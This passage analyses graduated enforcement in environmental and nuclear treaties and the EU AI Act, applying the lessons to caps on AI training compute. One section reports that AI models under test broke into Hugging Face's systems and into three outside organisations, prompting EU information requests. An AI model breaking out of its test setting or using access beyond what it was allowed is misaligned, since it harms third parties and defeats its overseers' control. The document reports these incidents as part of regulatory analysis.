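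In 1996 Russia still consumed 13,955 tonnes of controlled substances, weighted by their harm to the ozone layer. In 1998 the parties set dated targets, continued the aid under item A and cautioned Russia under item B that they would consider item C if it failed to comply (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision X/26*). Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000 but ended CFC production on 20 December 2000 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XIII/17*). Its 2001 data confirmed that it had stopped producing and consuming the older substances (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XIV/35*). The World Bank paid seven Russian producers $17.3 million only after confirming that their plants had closed, and it planned to monitor them for another five years (edie, *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*).

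Russia therefore took almost exactly the five extra years it had asked for. But the parties never gave it a right to that extra time, so other states had no such right to claim, and the donors paid for factory closures rather than promises.

The parties first officially used item C in 2025, against North Korea, which had exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023. It kept to the plan in 2020 and 2022 but exceeded the plan's limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024. After three cautions, the parties suspended its HCFC trade with all other parties until its data show that it complies again. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) also records North Korea's reply that the plan depended on equipment and technology it never received. UN sanctions over its nuclear weapons restrict such deliveries,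 so the reply may be partly true. If so, the parties punished a state that they hadn't been able to help. By July 2026 North Korea hadn't reported its 2025 data, which the committee needs before it can recommend ending the suspension.

### A breach that nobody reported: CFC-11

States had reported the end of nearly all CFC production by 2010. The amount of atmospheric CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, should then have fallen faster each year, but by 2013 its decline had slowed. In May 2018 scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and European universities published this finding and concluded that someone, probably in East Asia, was making the gas again.

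NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) explains how the scientists traced it. Thirteen remote stations measure the concentration of CFC-11 around the world. Because scientists know roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys the gas, they can work out how much must be entering it:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed that year

That gives a world total but doesn't show where the emissions came from. To locate the source, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations there rise briefly when polluted air passes, and a computer model traces the wind back to where that air came from. The increase in emissions came mainly from two Chinese provinces, Shandong and Hebei.

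| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, bought chemical samples online in China and found CFC-11 in the mixtures that factories use to make foam. The group thought that rules phasing out an HCFC had made the legal alternative expensive. In July 2018 China's delegation denounced the group's report as baseless. Four months later the delegation acknowledged that China's monitoring of these substances was "extremely weak", according to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024).

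Between August and October 2018, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in the products of ten and identified two production sites with 29.9 tonnes in total. Eastern China's emissions had risen by roughly 7,000 tonnes a year. The officials had found less than half a per cent of that amount, so either they missed most of the production or the producers had already stopped. China inspected again in 2019, offered rewards to informants and later increased its penalties.

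The parties never formally attributed the breach to China or punished it. Emissions still returned to their old level within about a year and a half, which looks like a success for persuasion backed by some pressure. China had received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country, and Japan remarked in 2018 that it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at the same level if recipients were still producing CFCs.

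The detection was also partly luck, as Stephen Montzka, who led the NOAA study, told Science News. Eastern China's decline explains about 60 per cent of the world decline, give or take 30 percentage points, and there are too few monitoring stations to locate the rest. The parties have been slow to fill this gap. Eight years after the discovery, the Multilateral Fund had set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects. According to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, the head of the treaty's secretariat said in 2025 that officials take countries' figures for destroyed HFC-23, another controlled gas, at face value.

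### Stopping trade: the wildlife convention

CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, can apply pressure more directly because its members can refuse to trade in the species it covers. Its Standing Committee, which acts between the main conferences, starts by offering a state in breach advice and help. It then asks for special reports, issues written cautions and public warnings, and sets deadlines for a plan to restore compliance. If these fail, it can recommend that all members suspend trade with the state in some or all listed species. The usual grounds are the lack of an adequate national law, three years without a trade report, or failure to protect a species from excessive exports.

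The legal scholar Peter Sand, who once headed the CITES secretariat, found in 2013 that about forty states had faced such suspensions since 1985 and that most had returned to compliance. Italy, for example, faced a suspension in 1992 and had it lifted the next year after tightening its law. The record is good, but most of these states only had to pass a law or send a report, which a government can do quickly if it wants to.

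Changing what a state does in practice is harder. Mexico had failed to stop illegal fishing for totoaba with nets that also kill the vaquita, a porpoise of which perhaps ten remain. In March 2023 CITES suspended Mexico's commercial trade in all listed species because its plan to stop the fishing was inadequate. CITES lifted the suspension in less than three weeks, once Mexico had written a better plan, whereas the World Bank had waited until factories in Russia closed. CITES also suspended Guinea's commercial trade in listed species in 2013, after officials had issued false permits for exported apes, and that suspension was still in force more than ten years later.

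### A deduction the offender never paid: the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised states a fixed allowance of greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. States that exceeded their allowance could buy more from others until a hundred days after experts had reviewed their figures. An Enforcement Branch of ten experts then decided whether each state had complied. If its members couldn't agree, they could decide by a three-quarters majority that included a majority of the members from industrialised states and a majority of those from developing states.

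A state still over its allowance had to write a plan and could no longer sell allowances. It also lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for each tonne of excess. An excess of 100 million tonnes would have reduced its next allowance by 130 million, and the additional 30 million worked like interest on a loan.

The state could avoid this penalty in two ways. It would negotiate its own next allowance, so it could ask for 130 million tonnes more and lose nothing. It could also leave the treaty. Canada had promised to emit 6 per cent less than in 1990 but was emitting far more. In December 2011 it gave the required year's notice, and it left sixteen days before the first period ended. Its environment minister said that staying would have meant buying about 14 billion Canadian dollars' worth of allowances. Canada never faced the deduction, and there was no penalty for leaving.

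Suspension from emissions trading, the milder penalty, worked better than the deduction. In April 2008 the Enforcement Branch barred Greece from trading because its system for measuring emissions was inadequate. Greece fixed the system and was trading again by November. Greece had lost a right with immediate value, whereas Canada's deduction applied to an allowance it never accepted.

### A last step without a veto: the Iran nuclear deal

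In the July 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to at most 3.67 per cent, enough for a power station but far below weapons grade, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it as uranium hexafluoride. In return, the UN, the United States and the European Union lifted sanctions. The other parties were Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

The dispute procedure followed a strict timetable unless all sides agreed to extend it. A joint commission had 15 days to settle a complaint. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both then had another 15, and the commission had 5 more to consider the board's opinion. After these 35 days, a dissatisfied party could stop keeping some or all of its own commitments and notify the UN Security Council. Under the mechanism known as the snapback, the old UN sanctions would return 30 days later, 65 days after the complaint, unless the Council voted to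 keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here a veto would bring them back, so Russia and China couldn't use theirs to protect Iran.

The United States broke away first, leaving in May 2018 and restoring its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The procedure gave Iran no remedy except to stop keeping its own commitments, which it did in steps after waiting a year.

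| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Announces that it will stop observing the limits on its stocks |
| July 2019 | Exceeds 300 kg, and a week later enriches to about 4.5 per cent |
| September 2019 | Drops the limits on developing advanced centrifuges |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at the underground site of Fordow |
| January 2020 | Drops the limit on the number of centrifuges |
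| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 per cent |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 per cent |

Iran took the early steps about sixty days apart and said it would reverse them if it got the promised economic benefits. It was itself using a graduated response. Each step was too small to justify ending the deal, but together they removed its main limits. Iran could have diluted or exported the uranium, but it couldn't undo what its engineers had learned about advanced centrifuges.

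Britain, France and Germany opened the Iran nuclear deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, then agreed to extend its deadlines because they wanted to save the deal. They triggered the snapback of UN sanctions only on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and inspectors had estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at about 440 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. A Security Council vote to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid, partly on the grounds that the Europeans had skipped earlier steps of the procedure.

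The snapback worked as designed, but it came more than six years after the first breach. Its severity may have contributed to the delay, because the Europeans had only one such measure and using it would have ended what remained of the deal. The snapback is also hard to reverse, because lifting the sanctions again takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto.

### Do states need help or punishment?

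Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, since they helped to write them and breaking them has drawbacks. Chayes and Chayes therefore attribute most breaches to unclear rules, a lack of money or administrative ability, or the time it takes to change an economy. Sanctions address none of these causes, are expensive for the states that impose them, and are rarely imposed on powerful states. *On Compliance* recommends managing breaches by clarifying the rules, publishing data and helping states to comply.

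George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They agreed that states mostly comply, but thought this was because most treaties ask for little that states wouldn't do anyway. A high rate of compliance with such treaties tells us little about a demanding one. The more a treaty asks a state to give up, the more the state can gain by cheating, and the larger the punishment has to be. In its simplest form, a state that is able to comply will do so if

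G < p × L

where G is its gain from cheating, p is the chance that the others will detect the breach and respond, and L is what their response costs it. If cheating is worth $10 billion and the chance is one half, the response has to cost more than $20 billion. If a stricter limit doubles the gain from cheating, it also doubles the response needed.

The formula doesn't apply to a state that can't comply, which is why Russia's case fits the management view fairly well. Russia had little money to convert its factories, and no threat would have changed that. But donors attached conditions to their funding, so the funding also worked as an incentive. The CFC-11 case also fits the management view if the Chinese government failed to notice what small foam factories were doing. The government gained little from their cheating and could stop it at little expense. Canada fits the other view, because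 it was rich enough to buy allowances, complying would have been expensive, and it lost nothing by leaving.

According to Victor, demanding limits need stronger enforcement but also make states less willing to accept it. Developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol partly to avoid its trade restrictions on outsiders, without knowing how they would meet its strict limits, so they resisted a strong procedure for breaches. Victor suggests negotiating limits and enforcement at the same time, so that no state accepts the limits first and weakens the enforcement afterwards.

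The reason for a breach probably depends on the type of compute limit. A reporting trigger requires a state to collect figures from its companies, and most failures to do that will come from mistakes or a lack of staff. A cap requires the leading AI states to give up models they could build and may badly want. In that case, a government may itself be the offender, because it is well able to comply but has much to gain from not doing so.

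### Small fines among neighbours

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known evidence for graduated penalties in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She studied communities that had shared forests, pastures and irrigation water for centuries without ruining them, and found that most punished a first offence lightly and repeated or serious ones more heavily. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught someone taking wood out of season could demand money and saké on the spot. In extreme cases, the village could shun or expel the offender.

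In Ostrom's account, a small first fine works because most people keep a rule as long as they believe others are keeping it too. The fine shows the offender that someone is watching, and shows everyone else that cheats get caught. A heavy fine for a farmer who took water in a desperate week might only cause resentment. A later review of 91 studies by Michael Cox and colleagues found good overall support for Ostrom's principles. However, the studies mostly compare communities, so they can't separate the effect of graduated penalties from that of everything else successful communities do.

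Rival states lack much of what made stepped responses work among the villagers. The villagers depended on one another for generations and couldn't easily leave, and one stolen load of wood didn't destroy the forest. They also wanted their neighbours to prosper, or at least didn't gain from their ruin. A state may see a rival's loss as its own gain, and will then treat even a small penalty as an attack. The United States and China also have no equivalent of a village council above them. Responding early and visibly to small breaches is probably still valuable, because states too will ask why they should keep a limit that others ignore.

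### What compute has and lacks

In these cases, stepped responses worked best when the parties could withhold a benefit, the accused state couldn't veto the finding of a breach, the last step was credible, and the offender could return to good standing.

| System | Benefit at stake | Can the accused block the decision? | Last step | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade and funding | No, in practice | Suspension of rights, officially first used in 2025 | Data that show compliance |
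| CITES | Legal wildlife trade | No | Trade suspension, used often | A new law, a report or an adequate plan |
| Kyoto Protocol | Emissions trading and the next allowance | No, but it can leave | 1.3-for-1 deduction, avoidable | A corrected system or a plan |
| Iran deal | Relief from sanctions | No | Snapback, used once | A new resolution, open to veto |

Advanced chips are an unusually good benefit to withhold from a state in breach, because so few companies can make them. However, an embargo stops only new deliveries. A state that already has 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in the next year at 40 per cent of peak speed, enough for some 1,200 training runs at a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The embargo would hurt the state mainly by leaving it behind as others install newer chips. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within hours, but this affects only users who rent machines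 abroad, and a government planning a secret training run would be unlikely to rent them from a rival.

Both measures also depend on which state is in breach. The United States and its partners control most of the supply chain, so they can threaten others with an embargo but can hardly be threatened with one. China is building its own chip industry, which will weaken the threat over time. A treaty could add benefits that every party values, such as shared access to large computers or help with inspections, but these will matter more to smaller states than to the United States and China, the two most important parties.

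The condition on the finding of a breach is the easiest to meet, since drafters can copy the Montreal rule that bars the accused state from taking part in the recommendation. They would have to avoid an ordinary referral to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. They could instead borrow from the snapback and let permission to buy chips lapse on a fixed date after a finding unless the parties voted to continue it, so a friendly state couldn't save the offender by blocking a decision.

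An embargo, the last step, also hurts the states that impose it. Their chip makers lose sales, and a government that takes a share of the revenue, as the United States arranged to do with H200 sales to China, loses that income. These losses make the threat of an embargo less credible, and even less so if the offender can retaliate, for instance by withholding minerals. Several smaller suspensions, each covering one class of chips or one cloud service, would be easier to use than a single snapback that ends the whole arrangement.

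Inspectors can confirm that a factory has closed, but not that a state has deleted every copy of a prohibited model, because a copy fits on a few storage drives. Suspended chip deliveries should therefore resume in return for something inspectors can see, such as placing the chips used for the training run under permanent monitoring. Kyoto's deduction suits a limit on a state's total compute over a year, because a later reduction can make up for an excess. It is not much use after a state trains a prohibited model, because training a smaller one the next year doesn't remove the danger of the first.

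### When one breach may be enough

All four systems assume that the harm from a breach grows slowly, leaving time to correct it. The ozone layer could tolerate five more years of Russian CFCs. If a single training run could produce a system that nobody can control, or give one state a decisive advantage, the later steps would come too late. They would also deter less, since a government that expects to win outright will not worry much about losing chip deliveries afterwards.

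Setting the cap below the dangerous level can restore some of that time. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and danger begins at 10^26. A site with 10,000 H100s would reach the cap in three days but would need 293 days to reach the dangerous level. The Iran deal's 65-day timetable would fit into that period if someone noticed the run early. If methods improved sixfold in a year (g = 6), the same capability would then take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and 49 days, and the timetable would be too slow. Without that improvement, a site with 100,000 chips would still reach 10^26 in only 29 days. The Montreal procedure, in which a complaint may take six months just to reach the committee, would be too slow in all but the first case.

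The steps can't follow the same order for every breach. If a report is late, or a training run slightly exceeds a cap set with a wide safety margin, the parties can begin with questions and help, as the Montreal Protocol's committee does, and reserve the embargo for states that persist. If there is strong evidence of a run far above the cap, a temporary pause has to come before the questions. Since the alarm may be false, the treaty should compensate the operator if inspectors don't confirm the suspicion. But a state that has decided to cheat may refuse to pause. Only controls that were in place before the run began can then stop it, such as chips that won't work together in large numbers without the inspectors' permission.

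## Responding in steps when a company is in breach

A government has more power over a company than treaty parties have over a state. It can demand records, impose fines and bar the company from its market, and the company has no veto. But the company usually knows far more about its models than the officials who supervise it, so the officials need its cooperation to find out what happened.

### The enforcement pyramid

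The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of how to combine persuasion and punishment in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, officials try to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, they send a warning, then seek a civil penalty, then a criminal one. At the narrow top, they suspend the company's licence and finally revoke it. If the company starts to cooperate, officials move back down the pyramid.

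A regulator can't easily tell what motivates a company. Some companies want to obey the law, and an immediate fine makes them resentful and less open. Others comply only when it benefits them, and will exploit a regulator who never does more than talk. Officials therefore begin gently and choose the next step based on how the company responds. Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion would work best when everyone knew the regulator could shut a company down. They also warned that companies won't believe the regulator will use a drastic penalty if it has nothing milder to use first. Europe had roughly this difficulty with the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran.

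The evidence gives the theory moderate support. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had poor records or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009) tested the pyramid more directly by surveying large Australian businesses, and found only modest effects. Cause and effect are hard to separate in studies like these because regulators tend to be harsher with companies that already behave badly.

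A regulator also has to notice that persuasion has failed, and often only the company can provide the evidence. A harsh step may stop the company from volunteering information, so officials may keep trying to persuade it indefinitely. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the aircraft's flight-control software. The agency grounded the aircraft only after a second fatal crash, two days after China had done so.

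Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to act if the regulator didn't. The EU has a weaker version for AI. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where a developer's employees can anonymously report a violation and answer questions. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about its provider, but the general public's complaint form doesn't cover the rules for general-purpose models. Business customers would rarely know that a compute figure is false, though one of the developer's engineers might.

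### The European sequence

The EU AI Act contains most of the pyramid's steps. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, carries them out for general-purpose models.

| Step | Article | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 52 | The provider reports within two weeks that a model meets the compute limit or will meet it |
| Structured dialogue | 91–93 | Officials may talk to the provider before they request information, model access or measures |
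| Information request | 91 | The provider has to supply documents by a deadline |
| Evaluation | 92 | Officials or independent experts examine the model |
| Requested measures | 93 | The provider has to correct a breach or reduce a risk |
| Binding commitments | 93 | The Commission makes the provider's own promises binding and ends the case |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | The provider has to limit the model's availability in the EU or remove it |
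| Fine | 101 | The provider pays up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The dialogue is optional, so a company can't insist on months of talks before it answers a formal request. The conditions for an evaluation are stricter. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states, and it can proceed only if the answers to an earlier request were inadequate or there is a systemic risk to investigate. According to the law firm CMS, a draft of the detailed rules would have let the Commission demand access to source code, model weights and the model's hosting infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that the final rules came into force on 10 August 2026 and also cover the choice of independent experts and a company's right to answer preliminary findings.

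Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a suspicious document alone isn't enough. A provider of a systemic-risk model can avoid an order by offering suitable commitments during its dialogue with the Commission. These commitments resemble the plans that states submit under the Montreal Protocol, except that the Commission can fine a company.

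A fine can come before other steps. Article 101 allows one if the provider, intentionally or negligently, breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer an information request properly, refuses access to the model or ignores a requested measure. As Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing an information request is therefore an offence in itself. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the missing documents would have revealed anything worse.

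### Daily penalties for systems, not models

A single fine is a poor way to make a company hand over documents, because the company may still prefer to keep them secret after paying. Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), introduced periodic penalties, which grow each day until the company complies. It caps them at 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. They can be used to enforce information requests, inspections, corrective orders and binding commitments.

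These penalties apply only to certain AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on models. They cover systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. They also cover systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The regulation did not change the articles on enforcement against models or the fines in Article 101. The AI Office could therefore impose daily penalties on a company for withholding documents about its chatbot, but not for withholding the training records of the model behind it.

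Inspection powers are split in the same way. For these AI systems, officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and order a company to keep its data. The articles on models give officials access to the model but no equivalent right to enter a building. To enforce a compute limit, officials would need these powers more for models than for systems, because the evidence is mostly in training logs, though many developers keep those logs outside Europe anyway.

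Even where they apply, daily penalties build up slowly. At 5 per cent of daily turnover, a company would have to resist for 219 days before it owed as much as the maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover. For AI systems, the Commission's draft procedure would also restart the five-year limit on penalties after any of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports the rules on time limits but calls for more protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. The AI Office needs information from outsiders to depend less on the companies.

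### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Just before that, the unit responsible had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The July regulation promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but only within the normal budget process.

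The AI Office sent its first information requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security and outside testing. It sent another to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with it. This closely follows the pyramid, since the companies that had ignored the informal step received the formal one. The unit therefore had nearly one of these companies to deal with for each member of staff.

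Two incidents during tests that summer presented a harder case. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents, but the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both, perhaps within the month. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

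Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research, and the models were being tested. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. A compute limit faces a similar difficulty if a company trains a very large model and uses it only internally, because most of the Act's duties concern models that companies put on the market.

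Four months is too short to show whether the AI Office will move to stronger measures when companies don't comply. A Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with providers, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its penalties where appropriate, and one of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. They have a point, because companies learn early whether a regulator will act on its threats. But the AI Office has so few staff that it might prepare a case badly, and losing that case in court could damage its credibility as much as a slow start would.

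### American states and the White House accord

California's SB 53 has far fewer steps. The state's attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a large developer fails to report a serious incident, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own published safety framework. The law has no step above that, such as an order to withdraw a model. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed set these limits at $10 million and $30 million.

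A $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a court case brings bad publicity and may force the company to disclose documents. Still, the penalty is too small to deter a company that would gain much from a breach, and is better suited to missing paperwork.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which help uncover false reports more directly than a larger fine would. A regulator can respond to a false report only if someone discovers it, and an auditor who sees the developer's records is more likely to discover it than an official who reads the published summary. But an auditor may be lenient with a developer that pays them and can replace them the next year, as accountants have sometimes been with their clients. Having the state pick the auditor, or requiring auditors to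 rotate, would reduce this problem.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends four layers of controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it includes no binding response if a company ignores it.

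In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States criticises the wording of the AI safety accord. It says that the signatories "believe each company should implement" the controls. Nobody can show that a company has broken a statement of belief, so a government lawyer would replace "should" with "will" or "shall". The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards. By contrast, the law requires the committee's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

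Short and Toffel's results partly support the accord, since plants were more likely to keep promises they hadn't made under threat. But inspectors also watched those plants closely, and the accord provides no inspectors. It could become the base of a pyramid if Congress later made the audits compulsory and attached penalties to them.

### A disputed count: 8 × 10^24 or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a provider documents a new model's training compute as 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European limit of 10^25, and therefore doesn't notify the Commission. The AI Office estimates from the number of chips and the length of the run that training used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the limit.

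The two figures differ by a factor of 1.6, which the difference between the hardware and architecture methods could explain. If the provider's figure is too low by the permitted 30 per cent, the true total is 1.14 × 10^25. If the AI Office's figure is 30 per cent too high, the true total is 1.0 × 10^25. Both figures can therefore be within the permitted error only if the true total is between these two numbers, which would put the model at or slightly above the limit. The gap is a good reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty.

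In the structured dialogue, the provider explains that it counted only the main training run. The rest of the difference turns out to come from two other activities:

| Activity | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Post-training | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

With post-training included, the model is still just below the limit, so whether it exceeds the limit depends on whether the synthetic data counts. The recital that includes such data isn't binding, so a provider that shows its calculation and defends its reading of the law is disagreeing with the regulator in good faith. It could notify the Commission anyway while maintaining its objection, which would protect it from later being accused of missing the deadline. The Commission could also designate the model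 even if it is below the limit, and the safety duties would then apply regardless of who was right about the count.

If the provider won't explain its figure, the AI Office can formally request the training logs. An offence then becomes much easier to prove, because the provider commits one if it ignores the request or if it negligently or intentionally leaves out the post-training runs. The logs might contain an internal calculation of 1.3 × 10^25 from before the model's release. If the company's lawyers had then advised in good faith that synthetic data didn't count, the dispute would still be a legal one. If managers had accepted the higher figure as correct but reported the lower one, they would have intentionally broken the duty to notify. Negligence falls between these cases, for instance if the company never made a proper estimate although it knew the model would be close to the limit.

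An evaluation would be of limited help in working out how much compute the company used. With access to the weights, experts can count the model's parameters but not the tokens it was trained on. If they found 200 billion parameters, the standard formula would imply about 6.7 trillion tokens for a main run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but they would need the data records to check that. The weights also contain no record of how much compute went into synthetic data. Evaluation is much better at showing whether the model is dangerous, which matters more than whether it is 4 per cent below the limit or 30 per cent above it.

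If the Commission concludes that the synthetic data counts, it can ask the provider to meet the duties that apply at the higher figure. If the provider then notifies the Commission and tests and secures its model, the Commission has little reason to impose a large fine, since Article 101 requires it to consider the gravity and duration of a breach. If the provider ignores the request, it commits a separate offence, and the counting dispute is no longer much of an excuse. Restricting the model over the count alone would probably be disproportionate. A restriction would be easier to justify if an evaluation had found a serious danger that the provider refused to address.

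### Why a restriction may deter more than a fine

The maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. The Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover, so it is a smaller share of current revenue for a company that is growing fast. If revenue has tripled since then, the fine equals less than four days of current sales. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. This is about twice Heim and Koessler's estimate of the compute cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run, so it could hurt a start-up badly.

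Suppose a model brings in 40 per cent of a company's revenue, and the company could release it one month earlier by skipping the required tests. The extra month is worth 3.3 per cent of annual turnover. If the company expects a 50 per cent chance of the maximum fine, which is 3 per cent of turnover, the expected fine is only 1.5 per cent. The profit from cheating is less than 3.3 per cent because running the model costs money, but a company in a close race may also value the lead over its competitors.

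A restriction costs more the longer it lasts. If European customers provide a quarter of the company's turnover, the revenue lost to a complete ban on sales to them would equal the maximum fine after 44 days and about four times that amount after six months. Customers who switch to a competitor may not come back. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-time penalty. He expects such corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

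The threat has limits. A ban in Europe doesn't stop a company from selling the model elsewhere or using it to build the next one, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Both measures also hurt European businesses that depend on the model, which makes officials reluctant to use them. The American government may also retaliate. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", as Soares reports.

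The Commission can make the threat more believable by starting with a narrower restriction. Article 93 lets it limit a model's availability without removing the model, so it could first stop sales to new customers or suspend only the function that caused concern. It could then extend the restriction if the company still didn't comply. This would give existing customers time to find a replacement before a full withdrawal.

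## Draft AI treaties tested on a suspected training run

No regulator can fine the United States or China, so a treaty that limits their training runs needs its own rules for changing the limit, inspecting suspected sites and responding to breaches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed attempt at such a treaty, MIRI's example treaty of November 2025. The treaty's fifteen articles are specific enough to test on a case in which one government suspects another of hiding a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips.

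### Caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

Three other proposals set numerical caps: *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre; and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* lists their limits. Some of the proposals limit a site's computing speed as well as the size of a training run, and the table converts those speeds into H100s.

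| Proposal | Cap on a run (FLOP) | Trigger for a run (FLOP) | Largest site allowed | Site that needs a licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | No limit | More than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | No limit | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s | 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s | 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s |

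As a precaution, MIRI wants to cap training compute below the level used for today's best models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so the draft only limits their further training and doesn't try to withdraw them. The treaty's technical staff can permit training runs above the cap for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects.

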